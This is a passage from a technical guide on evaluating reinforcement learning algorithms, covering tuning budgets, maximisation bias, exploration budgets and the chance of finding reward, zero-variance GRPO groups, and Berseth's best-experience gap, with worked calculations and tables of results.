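In the largest study of these questions so far, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), Omi, Bae and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten offline algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Half the datasets have continuous actions (mostly robots and mazes) and half have discrete ones (Atari games). Most pairs of algorithm and dataset received about 200 trials, chosen by random search and TPE. They rescaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the policy that generated the data gets 1, and summarised them mainly by the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores.

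On 49 datasets, Omi and colleagues compared their tuned policies with runs of the original code at its published recommended settings, or the closest available. BCQ was ahead of IQL at the recommended settings but behind it after tuning, on both summary measures. The code differed as well as the hyperparameters, so some of the reversal could come from implementation. They checked this only for CQL, and found that its original code performed about as well as their tuned version.

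To find out how many trials are enough, they measured how quickly smaller searches approached the results of the full 200. On the continuous tasks, most of the improvement in score came within 25 to 50 trials, but agreement with the full search's ranking of the algorithms, measured by Kendall's τ, was still improving after scores had begun to level off. Kendall's τ is the share of algorithm pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. (Ten algorithms make 45 pairs, so if nine pairs are reversed, τ is 36/45 − 9/45 = 0.6.) On Atari, the ranking was mostly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while scores kept climbing.

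Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. For someone testing a claimed ranking, this is probably a minimum, since finding a good configuration of each algorithm can take far fewer trials than determining which algorithm is better. They also use the ranking at 200 trials as their reference, and that ranking may change with more trials.

The study also found that scores varied more between hyperparameter configurations than between seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm-dataset pairs, or 83% after removing outliers. Running a single configuration with many seeds therefore misses the larger source of variation. Tuning only the learning rate may not help much either. It was the most influential hyperparameter for every algorithm on Atari, but on the continuous tasks the discount factor mattered most for BCQ and the number of hidden units for Decision Transformer.

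Someone who can't run even 25 trials can start from better defaults. Omi and colleagues took the top tenth of trials on each of a set of environments and set each hyperparameter to its median value among them. On 25 environments not used to choose the values, these settings scored 0.70, compared with 0.47 for the defaults of a popular code library and 0.93 for full tuning. They therefore gave half the benefit of full tuning without any trials on the new task.

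Even with 200 trials per pair, no algorithm was best throughout. ACT, which imitates short sequences of actions, led overall on the continuous tasks, and behavioural cloning on filtered data led on Atari. The choice of datasets could also change the winner. An algorithm other than ACT came first on both measures in 25% of random subsets of ten continuous datasets, and in 15% of subsets of 20. A sweep that overturns a result on a handful of tasks may therefore be weak evidence about how algorithms rank on others.

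### Checking the edges of the range

A large sweep can still miss good configurations if its ranges are too narrow. With one hyperparameter, a researcher can check for this by plotting score against value and seeing whether the curve is still rising at the end of the range. That plot is impractical for ten hyperparameters. If each value is drawn uniformly at random, 65% of configurations will by chance have at least one value in the top or bottom 5% of its range (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65).

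Omi and colleagues tested whether the search ranges cut off good values by comparing the top 10% of trials with all trials. If they did, configurations near the edge of a range should be more common in the top 10%. For BCQ, the shares were 85.4% and 85.2%, and the median difference across nine algorithms was 0.1 percentage points. They conclude that the ranges were wide enough.

Any sweep could include this check with little extra work, but it is not very sensitive. It pools all the hyperparameters, so the total may barely change when the best trials cluster at one edge of one range, because most of those configurations already had some other value near an edge. CQL had the largest difference, 83.3% against 78.5%. It also came last on the continuous tasks, so a wider search would be most worthwhile for CQL. Counting each edge of each hyperparameter separately would show where to widen the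 search.

### Why the winner's score is too high

A wide and well-stocked sweep creates a problem of its own. The score of each configuration is an average over a few seeds, and the configuration with the highest average is likely to be one that had good luck. Patterson and colleagues call the result maximisation bias. If Ḡₕ is the measured average for configuration h, then

E[ maxₕ Ḡₕ ] ≥ maxₕ E[ Ḡₕ ],

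so the best measured score is, on average, at least as high as the true score of the best configuration.

To estimate the size of the bias, suppose that every configuration is equally good, that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10, and that each configuration gets three seeds. Each configuration's mean score then has a standard error of 10/√3 = 5.8. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten means is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 8.9 points, above the true value. With 50 configurations, the highest is on average 2.25 standard errors, or 13.0 points, above it. If A were tuned over 50 configurations and the baseline over ten, A would therefore appear to lead by about four points on average even if the two algorithms were identical.

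Giving both algorithms the same number of trials doesn't always make the comparison fair, because picking the best configuration inflates the noisier algorithm's score more. For example, if A's scores vary twice as much between seeds as B's and each algorithm gets ten configurations, A's best score is 17.8 points too high and B's is 8.9 points too high.

The bias shrinks when the configurations' true scores differ more, because luck then has less influence on which one wins. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 20, the winner's measured score in a sweep of ten overstates its true score by only about 2.5 points. But the configurations that could plausibly come first are usually all fairly good. In JumpStart, scores within the top quarter varied about as much between configurations as between seeds, which suggests that luck largely determines which of that group wins.

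Expected-best curves have the same problem because they treat each measured score as the configuration's true performance. In the example with equally good configurations, the curve would rise by roughly nine points between one trial and ten, and a reader would wrongly conclude that tuning improves the algorithm's performance.

### Fresh seeds after selection

The standard remedy is to run the sweep, pick the best configuration, then train it again with new seeds and report only the new scores. Those scores don't depend on the luck that helped the configuration get picked, so their average is an unbiased estimate of its performance.

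Patterson and colleagues consider this two-stage approach a reasonable place to start and much better than tuning in one stage, but it discards all the first-stage runs and doesn't account for the chance that the first stage picked the wrong configuration. With ten seeds per configuration in the sweep and 100 for the winner, the final confidence interval will be narrow, but it describes only the chosen configuration. Because that may not be the best one, the result tends to understate what the algorithm can do.

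Their alternative is a bootstrap, which resamples each configuration's existing runs with replacement, averages them, and takes the highest average across configurations. Repeating this many times shows, without more training, how much the best score would vary if someone reran the sweep. The bootstrap is useful for judging uncertainty, but it doesn't replace fresh seeds, because each repetition picks the winner and scores it on the same resample. The average over repetitions therefore can't be lower than the original best score, which was already too high.

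A budget curve can use fresh seeds too. The researcher sorts the configurations by their sweep scores, as before, but replaces v₍ᵢ₎ in the formula with each configuration's average on new seeds. The curve then gives the expected true performance of whichever configuration would have won after b trials. This requires new runs for every configuration, not just the winner.

In offline reinforcement learning, whether new training seeds are necessary depends on the claim. Someone who trains eight policies and deploys the best one keeps any benefit from a lucky training seed, so they need only new evaluation episodes. The bandit protocol provides for this by scoring the chosen policy on its true average. A claim about an algorithm or configuration requires new training seeds because it concerns the results other people will get when they train it themselves.

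Eimer and colleagues measured how much performance drops on new seeds. They tuned PPO on Acrobot with several search methods, each with a budget of ten full training runs, and tested the winning configurations on ten seeds that the search had not used. They repeated each search five times. The scores below are negated rewards, so lower is better.

| Seeds per configuration in tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, test seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, test seeds |
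|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
| 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

DEHB scores better than random search on the tuning seeds in the first three rows, but far worse on the test seeds in all four. With one, three or five tuning seeds, its test scores are more than four times as bad as its tuning scores. This drop is much larger than the calculation for normally distributed noise predicts, probably because some configurations work on a few seeds and fail almost completely on others. The table is good evidence that tuning scores can mislead, but poor evidence against DEHB in general, because the test results vary a lot between repetitions and DEHB was the most consistent method in the same paper's larger experiments.

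With random search, the gap between tuning and test scores shrank from 59 points with one tuning seed to about 11 with three. More tuning seeds did not help DEHB here. Eimer and colleagues found that using more than three often made test performance worse, and suggest that evaluating on many seeds makes the search harder. They recommend keeping tuning and test seeds separate, reporting both, and giving the baseline the same tuning budget and test seeds as the new method. They also warn against comparing the new method's score on its tuning seeds with the baseline's score on new seeds, which is easy to do by accident. In the one-seed random search, that mistake alone would have inflated the new method's score by 59 points.

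## Exploration budget and the chance of finding reward

Tuning can't help an algorithm whose runs never reach a reward, because every configuration scores zero and there is no basis for choosing between them. A run's chance of finding reward depends on how many attempts it makes and how likely each attempt is to succeed.

### What the budget counts

The exploration budget is the amount of experience a training run may collect in search of reward, counted in steps, episodes or rollouts. It is separate from the tuning budget, which covers the configurations a researcher tries, and from total compute, which also includes network updates. If a researcher tries 20 configurations with three seeds each and allows every run 50,000 rollouts, the experiment generates three million rollouts. The exploration budget is still 50,000, because the runs don't share experience. Compute can also grow while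 the exploration budget stays fixed, as in Kielak's modified Rainbow, which made 32 times as many updates per interaction as the usual version.

The budget should include experience the algorithm throws away. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards zero-variance groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of useful ones, so its update count understates how much it explored. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) compared DAPO with a method that predicts, before sampling any answers, which prompts will produce mixed results. DAPO generated 2.1 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy.

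Language-model training also has to divide its rollouts among many prompts. Koyluoglu's largest runs generated 32,000 rollouts from a pool of 37,970 prompts, so the average prompt received less than one attempt. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "exploration budget" to mean the number of rollouts for a single prompt. That number is more useful when a dispute concerns the hardest prompts.

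### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

When p is small, (1 − p)ᴺ is close to e⁻ᵖᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives pN = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of finding reward. With 1/p attempts, which produce one success on average, the chance is only 63%.

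The table applies the formula to a task on which one rollout in 10,000 succeeds (p = 0.0001).

| Rollouts per run | One run finds reward | None of three seeds finds reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | Below 0.0001% |

With 2,000 rollouts, an algorithm that would learn the task easily after its first success will more often than not score zero on all three seeds. A rival whose attempts succeed ten times as often would find reward in 86% of its runs. The rival would probably win, and a reader might take the three identical zeros as a sign that the result was reliable. At 50,000 rollouts both algorithms would almost always find reward, and the comparison would depend on what they did with it. (Finding reward doesn't guarantee learning from it, which is why researchers also measure the best-experience gap, the difference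 between the best returns in training and the learned policy's average.)

By the same rule, if N attempts all fail, p is probably below 3/N, but it need not be zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps, and concludes that the model could not have learned the task even in principle. The zeros alone do not establish this. If each step had used 512 rollouts, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, they would show only that p was probably below about one in 27,000.

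### When the success rate changes before the first reward

The formula treats p as fixed until the first success. This is exact for plain GRPO on a single prompt, because a group of wrong answers produces no update. It is less accurate for many other algorithms. For example, DQN lowers epsilon on a schedule, so its early attempts are more random than its later ones, and an entropy bonus changes the policy whether or not any reward arrives.

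Success on other prompts can also change p. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, identified 147 mathematics problems that a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, had failed in all of 64 attempts. They then tracked these problems during an ordinary GRPO run on the full set of 2,000 they came from. The average chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose to about 24% by step 400 and then levelled off. At step 1,200, the model still gave no correct answer in eight attempts on more than three-quarters of the 147 problems. A calculation that held p fixed would therefore have been too pessimistic about a minority of them.

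Training on easier tasks seems to help only when the model learns something from them that the harder task requires. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes. The model never succeeded with the standard algorithm or with three methods designed for sparse reward. When half of the training graphs had only five branches of five nodes, the model trained with the standard algorithm eventually learned to solve the larger graphs too. Graphs with two branches of five nodes didn't help, because the model often learned to try just two branches. Graphs with five branches of two nodes didn't help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection.

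Sampling noise can easily look like a change in p. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, study the moment a prompt first yields a correct answer. They continued training twice from the same checkpoint, changing only the sampling randomness, and checked each prompt with 64 rollouts. In the better continuation, an average of 120 training prompts went from unsolved to solved, but 116 went the other way. Many of these prompts probably had a small, stable p. A prompt with p = 0.01 has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so it would often switch between solved and unsolved even if the model stayed the same.

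Zhu and colleagues also propose a version of GRPO that penalises some wrong answers more than others when every answer in a group is wrong. This version can change p before it finds any reward, so its chance of finding reward may differ from the one calculated from the initial model.

If p differs between seeds or prompts, using the average p overstates the chance of success. Suppose p is 0.0002 for half the seeds and zero for the rest. With the average of 0.0001, the formula gives a 99.3% chance of finding reward in 50,000 rollouts, but only about half the runs would find any.

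### Why a larger budget may not be enough

If p is small enough, no practical number of attempts will find reward. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues illustrate this in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) with a task in which an agent starts at the top left of a grid with N rows and N columns. At each step it moves down one row and either left or right. A chest at the bottom right contains either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, and the agent can open it only by choosing right at every step. Each move right also gives a reward of −0.01/N.

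With N rows, an agent that picks left or right at random opens the chest with probability (1/2)ᴺ per episode, so it needs 2ᴺ episodes on average. That is 1,024 episodes for 10 rows, about a million for 20, and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Since each extra row doubles the number of episodes needed, multiplying the exploration budget by ten lets the agent handle only about three more rows.

Learning makes the agent less likely to reach the chest. The agent soon learns that moving right incurs a penalty, and it has no evidence yet that the chest is worth reaching, so its greedy action becomes left. Under an epsilon-greedy rule with epsilon at 0.1, it then moves right with probability 0.05 per step. For ten rows, the chance of opening the chest in one episode falls from one in 1,024 to about one in ten trillion.

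A better exploration method can solve the task quickly. Osband and colleagues have the agent draw a plausible estimate of each action's value at the start of each episode and follow it throughout. In about half of these estimates, the chest is treasure, and the agent then heads right consistently instead of changing direction at random. In the idealised version of this method, the expected learning time is at most 2N episodes for a grid with N rows, or 100 episodes for 50 rows. They also simulated a practical version on the 50-row grid, and it learned far sooner than random action would be expected even to reach the chest.

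The example is deliberately extreme. Only one sequence of moves succeeds, no reward marks progress along the way, and small penalties discourage the correct moves. Most tasks are easier to explore, but the example shows that poor exploration can still explain why an algorithm fails with ten times the budget.

The quality of attempts matters in the same way for language models, even though they don't choose their words at random. Zhu and Han gave their model part of a stronger model's solution to each of the 147 problems and measured its average chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

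| Share of the solution shown | Chance of a success in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| 100% | 85.4% |

If every problem had the same p, the model would need about 150 attempts per problem without a hint to match the 34% it achieved in eight attempts with the shortest hint. It would need more if p varied between problems.

A few successes can be enough to start learning. In a simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on easy problems but stayed at 0.0% on hard ones. A version that learned from guided answers reached 99.5% on the hard problems, although it accepted an average of only 7.4 such answers per run. The same difficult decisions recurred across problems, so each success helped with many others. So few successes would probably help less on more varied problems. Guidance also complicates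 comparisons, because an algorithm that receives hints may beat one that doesn't for reasons unrelated to how it updates the policy.

### How often GRPO learns nothing from a group

GRPO needs both correct and wrong answers in a group. If a prompt has success rate p, all G answers are correct with probability pᴳ and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. The chance of a zero-variance group is therefore

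pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | Almost 0 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt the model answers correctly 99% of the time wastes as many groups as one it answers correctly 1% of the time. Li and colleagues calculate that a prompt with p = 0.01 needs 100 rollouts on average before its rewards differ, and 229 rollouts to have a 90% chance of differing rewards.

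A larger group is more likely to be useful, but a fixed budget then covers fewer prompts. For example, 512 rollouts could be spent on 64 prompts with eight rollouts each, or on eight prompts with 64 rollouts each. If p = 0.01 for every prompt, a group of eight is useful with probability 7.7%, and the expected number of useful groups is 64 × 0.077 = 4.9. A group of 64 is useful with probability 47.4%, but the expected number of useful groups falls to 3.8. Both arrangements produce 5.12 correct answers on average, but a larger group is more likely to contain two or more of them, when one is enough to make it useful.

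The number of useful groups isn't enough on its own to choose between arrangements. Using 256 prompts with two rollouts each would produce even more useful groups, 5.1, but the average of two rewards is a very rough estimate of a prompt's expected reward. Group size also matters less for finding reward over a whole run. A prompt that appears in eight groups of eight gets 64 attempts, and if p stays fixed, its chance of producing at least one useful group is again 47.4%. Experiments that vary the number of prompts and rollouts can show which arrangement trains the better model.

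Zero-variance groups are common. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got none or all of eight answers right on 51.4% of the prompts in Koyluoglu's pool. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point of training. Li and colleagues tracked all-wrong and all-correct groups separately in a run with eight rollouts per prompt. The all-wrong share peaked near 95% in the first 70 steps and was around 20% late in training, while the all-correct share rose to 40%. Only the all-wrong groups are a sign that the model is failing to find reward, so combining both kinds in a single figure can mislead.

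Li and colleagues respond by moving rollouts from prompts that need few to prompts that need many, giving some hard prompts 93. This increased the share of rollouts that contributed to learning by 20–40% and raised benchmark scores by two to four points on average, without increasing the total number of rollouts. Koyluoglu points out that methods for selecting prompts cannot help a prompt with p = 0, and the same is true of reallocating rollouts.

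### What POPE found on hard problems

Standard ways of encouraging exploration may fail when p is very low. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on mathematics problems that a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed in all 128 attempts. It allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, because cutting answers short can make a problem look harder than it is. The 128 failures don't mean that p is zero, and in a later evaluation the untrained model solved 0.57% of these problems per attempt. At that rate, about 96% of groups of eight attempts would have zero reward variance.

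Adding an entropy bonus and a penalty for moving away from the original model left the share of solvable problems close to that of ordinary GRPO. The policy became much more random early in training, and the model never recovered. A looser upper clipping limit, intended to let the model learn more from rare correct answers, also increased randomness, but the model didn't solve noticeably more problems. The researchers' explanation is that one or two updates can't make a rare answer likely, but do make the model less confident in its usual choices.

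They also tried rewarding the model for getting at least one of k answers right. Performance fell as k increased. This objective still gives no signal when every answer is wrong, and when one is correct, it reduces the difference in reward between that answer and the others.

POPE gives the model the opening of a human-written solution as a hint. For each problem, the researchers look for the shortest opening that leads to at least one success, then train on equal numbers of problems with and without the hint. The table shows success rates on the hard problems when the model is tested without hints.

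| Training problems | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with hints | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Ordinary training on the hard problems alone accounts for most of the improvement in single-attempt success, so the model can learn from them without hints. Hints make a larger difference to the number of problems the model can solve within 16 attempts, and their effect is also larger when the training set includes easy problems.

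Qu and colleagues attribute the harm from easy problems to ray interference, in which training favours problems that already earn reward at the expense of the rest. A smaller exploration budget may also contribute. There were 256 hard problems, so if all runs had the same length, adding 1,000 easy ones would leave each hard problem with about a fifth as many rollouts. An experiment with one hard and one easy problem is more informative because the researchers plotted success against the number of rollouts spent on the hard problem, and hints still reduced the number needed for success.

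The same experiment helps explain why Prakash and Buvanesh had more success with easy problems. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning of the hard one, while an unrelated problem of similar difficulty slowed it considerably. The smaller graphs that worked for them required the same kind of search as the larger ones, whereas a general collection of easy mathematics problems may have little in common with a particular hard one.

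The entropy bonus and looser clipping may have failed because of the hyperparameters chosen. Qu and colleagues note that results were very sensitive to the upper clipping limit, and their table of training settings doesn't give an entropy coefficient. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) provides some independent support for the entropy result. It describes earlier tests in which small coefficients had little effect, a large one made entropy grow rapidly, and one that kept entropy stable did no better than the baselines. It also links the value of an entropy bonus to the initial policy and the task, so a sweep on POPE's own hard problems would be a more direct test.

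## Telling a failure to explore from a failure to learn

An agent that ends training with an average score of 10 may never have scored more than 10, or it may have scored 500 many times and failed to learn from it. The final score is the same in both cases, but the training logs show which one occurred. Reading them is the quickest way to test the objection that the losing algorithm had too little chance to find reward, because it requires no retraining.

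### What to read from a finished run

The time to first reward is the number of steps, episodes or rollouts before a run first receives a reward. Some runs never receive one, and leaving them out of the average makes an algorithm look better at exploring than it is. If two runs receive their first reward after 5,000 and 8,000 episodes and a third has received none after 50,000, the average of the successful runs is 6,500. The median of all three is 8,000, however long the third run would have taken.

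The number of rewarded episodes shows how much the algorithm had to learn from. DQN can learn more than PPO from the same number, because it reuses its experience for much longer. The number also partly reflects learning, since an agent that improves will be rewarded more often. Plotting each algorithm's average return against the number of rewarded episodes it has had so far gives a fairer comparison. If the two curves coincide but one algorithm accumulates rewarded episodes sooner, the difference between them lies in exploration.

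Counting rewarded episodes can mislead when a task has more than one source of reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, places an agent on a grid with a goal and some pits, and changes the reward for falling into a pit to +5. In all ten seeds, every training episode ended in a pit, so exploration was perfect by this count. However, an exact calculation shows that the best policy heads for the goal, which gives a return of 6.38, compared with about 4.0 for a pit. The pits are nearer the start and end the episode, so the agent rarely learned what the goal was worth. Logging the size and source of each reward would reveal this kind of failure.

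For GRPO, the corresponding measurement is the share of groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, which *LEEPS* (2026) calls the non-trivial ratio. Some methods choose promising prompts before sampling, and others discard zero-variance groups afterwards. Either step raises the ratio even if the policy is unchanged, so a comparison needs to measure it on the same prompts for every method, before any filtering.

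The log should also separate all-wrong groups from all-correct ones, as in the run that Li and colleagues tracked. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 58.8% of the 16,882 steps in a GRPO run on mathematics problems produced zero-variance groups, and that the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The paper concludes that the problem does not go away as the model trains. But if the rise came from all-correct groups, it was a sign that the model was improving.

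A policy can change even when the algorithm isn't learning from reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a small model on 190 problems that it had answered either always correctly or always wrongly in 512 attempts. The policy still changed, but mainly because of the penalty that ties it to the original model.

If a log shows no reward, the experiment may be faulty. *What Broke & Why* advises checking the answer extractor, the code that reads the final answer out of a model's text, because a broken extractor can mark correct answers wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests checking whether a random policy ever earns a reward and whether a hand-written expert can solve the task. It also warns that a safety filter may replace many different proposed actions with the same safe one. The agent can then appear to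 explore while repeating the same action, so the log needs to record both the proposed and the executed action.

### Berseth's best-experience gap

The measurements above show whether an agent found reward, but not whether its final policy is as good as the experience it had. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed measuring this with the best-experience gap. The calculation has four steps:

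1. Record the return of every training episode. Berseth provides a small piece of code that does this for any algorithm.
2. Calculate V_best, the value of the best experience, from those returns.
3. Calculate V_policy, the average return of the learned policy, and V_initial, the average return of the policy before training.
4. Divide the gap by the largest improvement that the best experience would allow:

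(V_best − V_policy) / (V_best − V_initial).

The normalised gap is 0 if the policy matches its best experience and 1 if it is no better than when training began. For example, if the best experience averages 500, the policy 200 and the initial policy 50, the gap is (500 − 200)/(500 − 50) = 0.67. Normalising lets us average the gap over tasks with different scoring systems.

Berseth calculates V_best in three ways. The first is the return of the best single trajectory (the states and actions in one episode), which is most appropriate when the environment has no randomness. The second is the average return of the top 5% of all episodes. The third is the average return of the top 5% of recent episodes, which is the fairest test of learning because an agent can hardly learn from experience it has already discarded.

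The experiments used DQN and PPO, with four seeds each, in environments including simulated robots, several Atari games, MinAtar (a set of simplified Atari games) and Craftax, a survival game. Berseth reports that the best experience was two to three times better than the learned policy's performance. On the five Atari games chosen to represent the full set, the normalised gap was about 0.68. The gap was similar whether measured against recent or all experience, which suggests the agents were still regularly producing good episodes. PPO had almost no gap on HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner.

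The result on *Montezuma's Revenge* is the most surprising, because this game is the standard example of a failure to explore. The policy's average return stayed near zero, but the top 5% of episodes scored far higher, even when only recent episodes were counted. (The text attributes this run to DQN, but the figure's caption attributes it to PPO.) The agent was finding some reward but not learning to get it consistently. It may also have been failing to explore, since the gap compares a policy only with the agent's own experience. An agent that occasionally reaches the first reward in a game and never sees the rest can have a large gap and still need much better exploration.

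Berseth also tested whether more exploration would help, using random network distillation (RND), which gives the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Adding RND raised returns, but it also widened the gap for PPO on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Space Invaders* and Craftax. Berseth concludes that better exploration makes learning from experience harder. A less worrying explanation is that an agent rewarded for seeking novelty will vary its behaviour more, so its episodes will differ more in score and the top 5% will be further from the average even if the agent learns just as well.

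Larger networks also widened the gap. For DQN on two Atari games, the gap was bigger with an 18-layer network than with the usual three-layer one. For PPO on HalfCheetah, it grew with the number of layers. Because network size is a hyperparameter, a large gap can be due to the configuration rather than the algorithm.

### How much of the gap is luck

A best-experience gap can appear even when the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose an agent already has the best possible policy, and chance events in the environment make its returns follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The average of the top 5% of a normal distribution is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so V_best is about 141. If the initial policy scored 50, the normalised gap is 41/91 = 0.45, even though no algorithm could reduce it.

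The best single trajectory is more biased, and the bias grows with the length of the run. In the same example, the best of 1,000 episodes would score about 165 on average and the best of 10,000 about 177, so an agent that trained for longer would seem to waste more of its experience.

If returns are normally distributed, luck alone can make the top 5% of episodes average twice the overall mean when the standard deviation is about half the mean, and three times the overall mean when the standard deviation nearly equals it. The headline figure of two to three times is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much each policy's returns vary. Sparse rewards can produce much larger ratios. If an agent earns 100 points in one episode out of 20 and nothing in the others, its average is 5 and its top 5% averages 100.

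The speed of learning also affects the estimate. Suppose two agents both learn the policy in the example, one almost immediately and the other at the start of the last tenth of its run, after scoring much lower until then. The top 5% of all episodes averages 141 for the fast learner but only 116 for the slow learner, because the slow learner's top 5% is the better half of its final tenth. The fast learner therefore has the larger gap, even though the final policies are identical. Using recent experience largely avoids this problem.

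Berseth acknowledges that the estimate may be too high, and so also tests fully deterministic MinAtar games, where the best trajectory's score is achievable because repeating its actions always produces the same score. The best trajectory still scored higher than the top 5% of all experience, which scored higher than the learned policy.

This is a good answer to the objection that the high scores were unrepeatable luck, but only for games without randomness. It also doesn't show that the agent failed to learn. DQN takes some random actions throughout training, and one bad action can ruin an episode. When Berseth removed these random actions, the policy did well on the MinAtar versions of *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, and on *Breakout* it came close to the top 5% of all experience. Much of the gap on *Breakout* therefore came from the random actions, and the network had learned more than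 the average return suggested. Removing the randomness from PPO's policy did not help on HalfCheetah or *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the policy did poorly without it.

In environments with randomness, a researcher can estimate how much of the gap is due to luck by freezing the final policy, running it for as many episodes as the recent window contains, and averaging the top 5% of its scores. If the frozen policy averages 100 and its top 5% averages 141, then a recent top 5% of 141 in training is not evidence of wasted experience. A figure of 180 would leave 39 points that this kind of luck does not explain. This method can overestimate luck, because some of the frozen policy's best episodes may come from good choices that it makes only occasionally and could learn to make every time. Replaying the actions from those episodes with fresh randomness helps to separate good choices from luck.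 If the scores stay high, the choices were probably good, but a fall is harder to interpret because a fixed list of actions can't respond to events as a policy can.

### What the logs imply for the objection

The table lists what different patterns in the losing algorithm's logs would mean for the objection that it had too little chance to find reward.

| Loser's logs | Meaning for the objection | What to check next |
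|---|---|---|
| No reward in any run | It holds, and the comparison does not test the learning rule | The reward code, then a larger budget |
| Reward in some seeds only | It may explain much of the difference | Scores of the seeds that found reward |
| Plenty of reward, poor policy | It fails | Learning rate and other learning settings |
| Plenty of reward, all from a lesser source | It holds for the better source | Whether the winner found the better source |
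| Reward early, none later | Undecided | Whether the updates ended exploration |

If the losing algorithm never reached a reward, an author can still say that the winner solved the task within the budget and the loser did not. That may be a real advantage in exploration. But the comparison doesn't support the claim that the winner's update rule makes better use of reward, because the loser's rule had no reward to learn from. The zeros for ACER and A2C on *Freeway* in the original PPO comparison could be failures to explore, and a count of rewarded episodes would show whether they are.

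Average scores can hide a failure to explore. Suppose the winning algorithm scores 850, 880 and 900 on three seeds, for an average of 877, and the losing one scores 0, 0 and 900, for an average of 300. The loser matched the winner's best score in one run, so if the logs show that its other two runs never found reward, the problem may be exploration rather than learning. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that more seeds and a larger exploration budget are better next steps than a new learning rate.

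If the losing agent received plenty of reward and still failed, lack of exploration doesn't explain the failure. How much reward is plenty depends on the task, but the winner's log gives a rough guide. If the winner began to improve after about 30 rewarded episodes and the loser has had 3,000, another 3,000 are unlikely to help. Bad tuning could still be the cause. The loser's learning rate may be too high, its network too large, its batches too small or its discount factor too low. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 500 steps after the decisive action counts for only 0.7% of its value, so the agent may collect the reward often but give little credit to the action that led to it.

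Reward that appears early and then stops is harder to interpret, because too high a learning rate can end exploration. Repeating the run with a lower learning rate would test whether this happened.

Berseth also uses the gap to rank algorithms. If A and B reach the same score but A generated better experience on the way, Berseth considers B the better algorithm because it made full use of what it found. This ranking is questionable because an algorithm can achieve a small gap by exploring very little, so that its best episodes are no better than its average ones. A's unused experience may also mean that A would overtake B with a better learning rate. On the five Atari games, DQN scored higher than PPO but had a larger gap in recent experience. Berseth infers from this that PPO would gain more than DQN from better exploration. That prediction is worth testing, but the gap alone doesn't establish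 it.

### Training both algorithms on the same experience

A stronger test is to give both algorithms the same experience and compare what they learn from it. Any remaining difference can't come from one algorithm finding more reward.

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on 60 Atari games, explicitly to separate an algorithm's ability to exploit experience from its ability to explore. They trained five DQN agents on each game for 200 million frames, saved everything the agents experienced, and then trained several algorithms on the saved data alone. DQN predicts the average return, QR-DQN predicts the whole distribution of possible returns, and REM, their own method, trains on random mixtures of many value estimates. The table gives scores after five times as many updates as the original agents made, where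 0 is random play and 100 is the fully trained online DQN.

| Algorithm | Median score | Games won against online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83.4 | 17 |
| DQN with Adam | 111.9 | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9 | 45 |
| REM | 123.8 | 49 |

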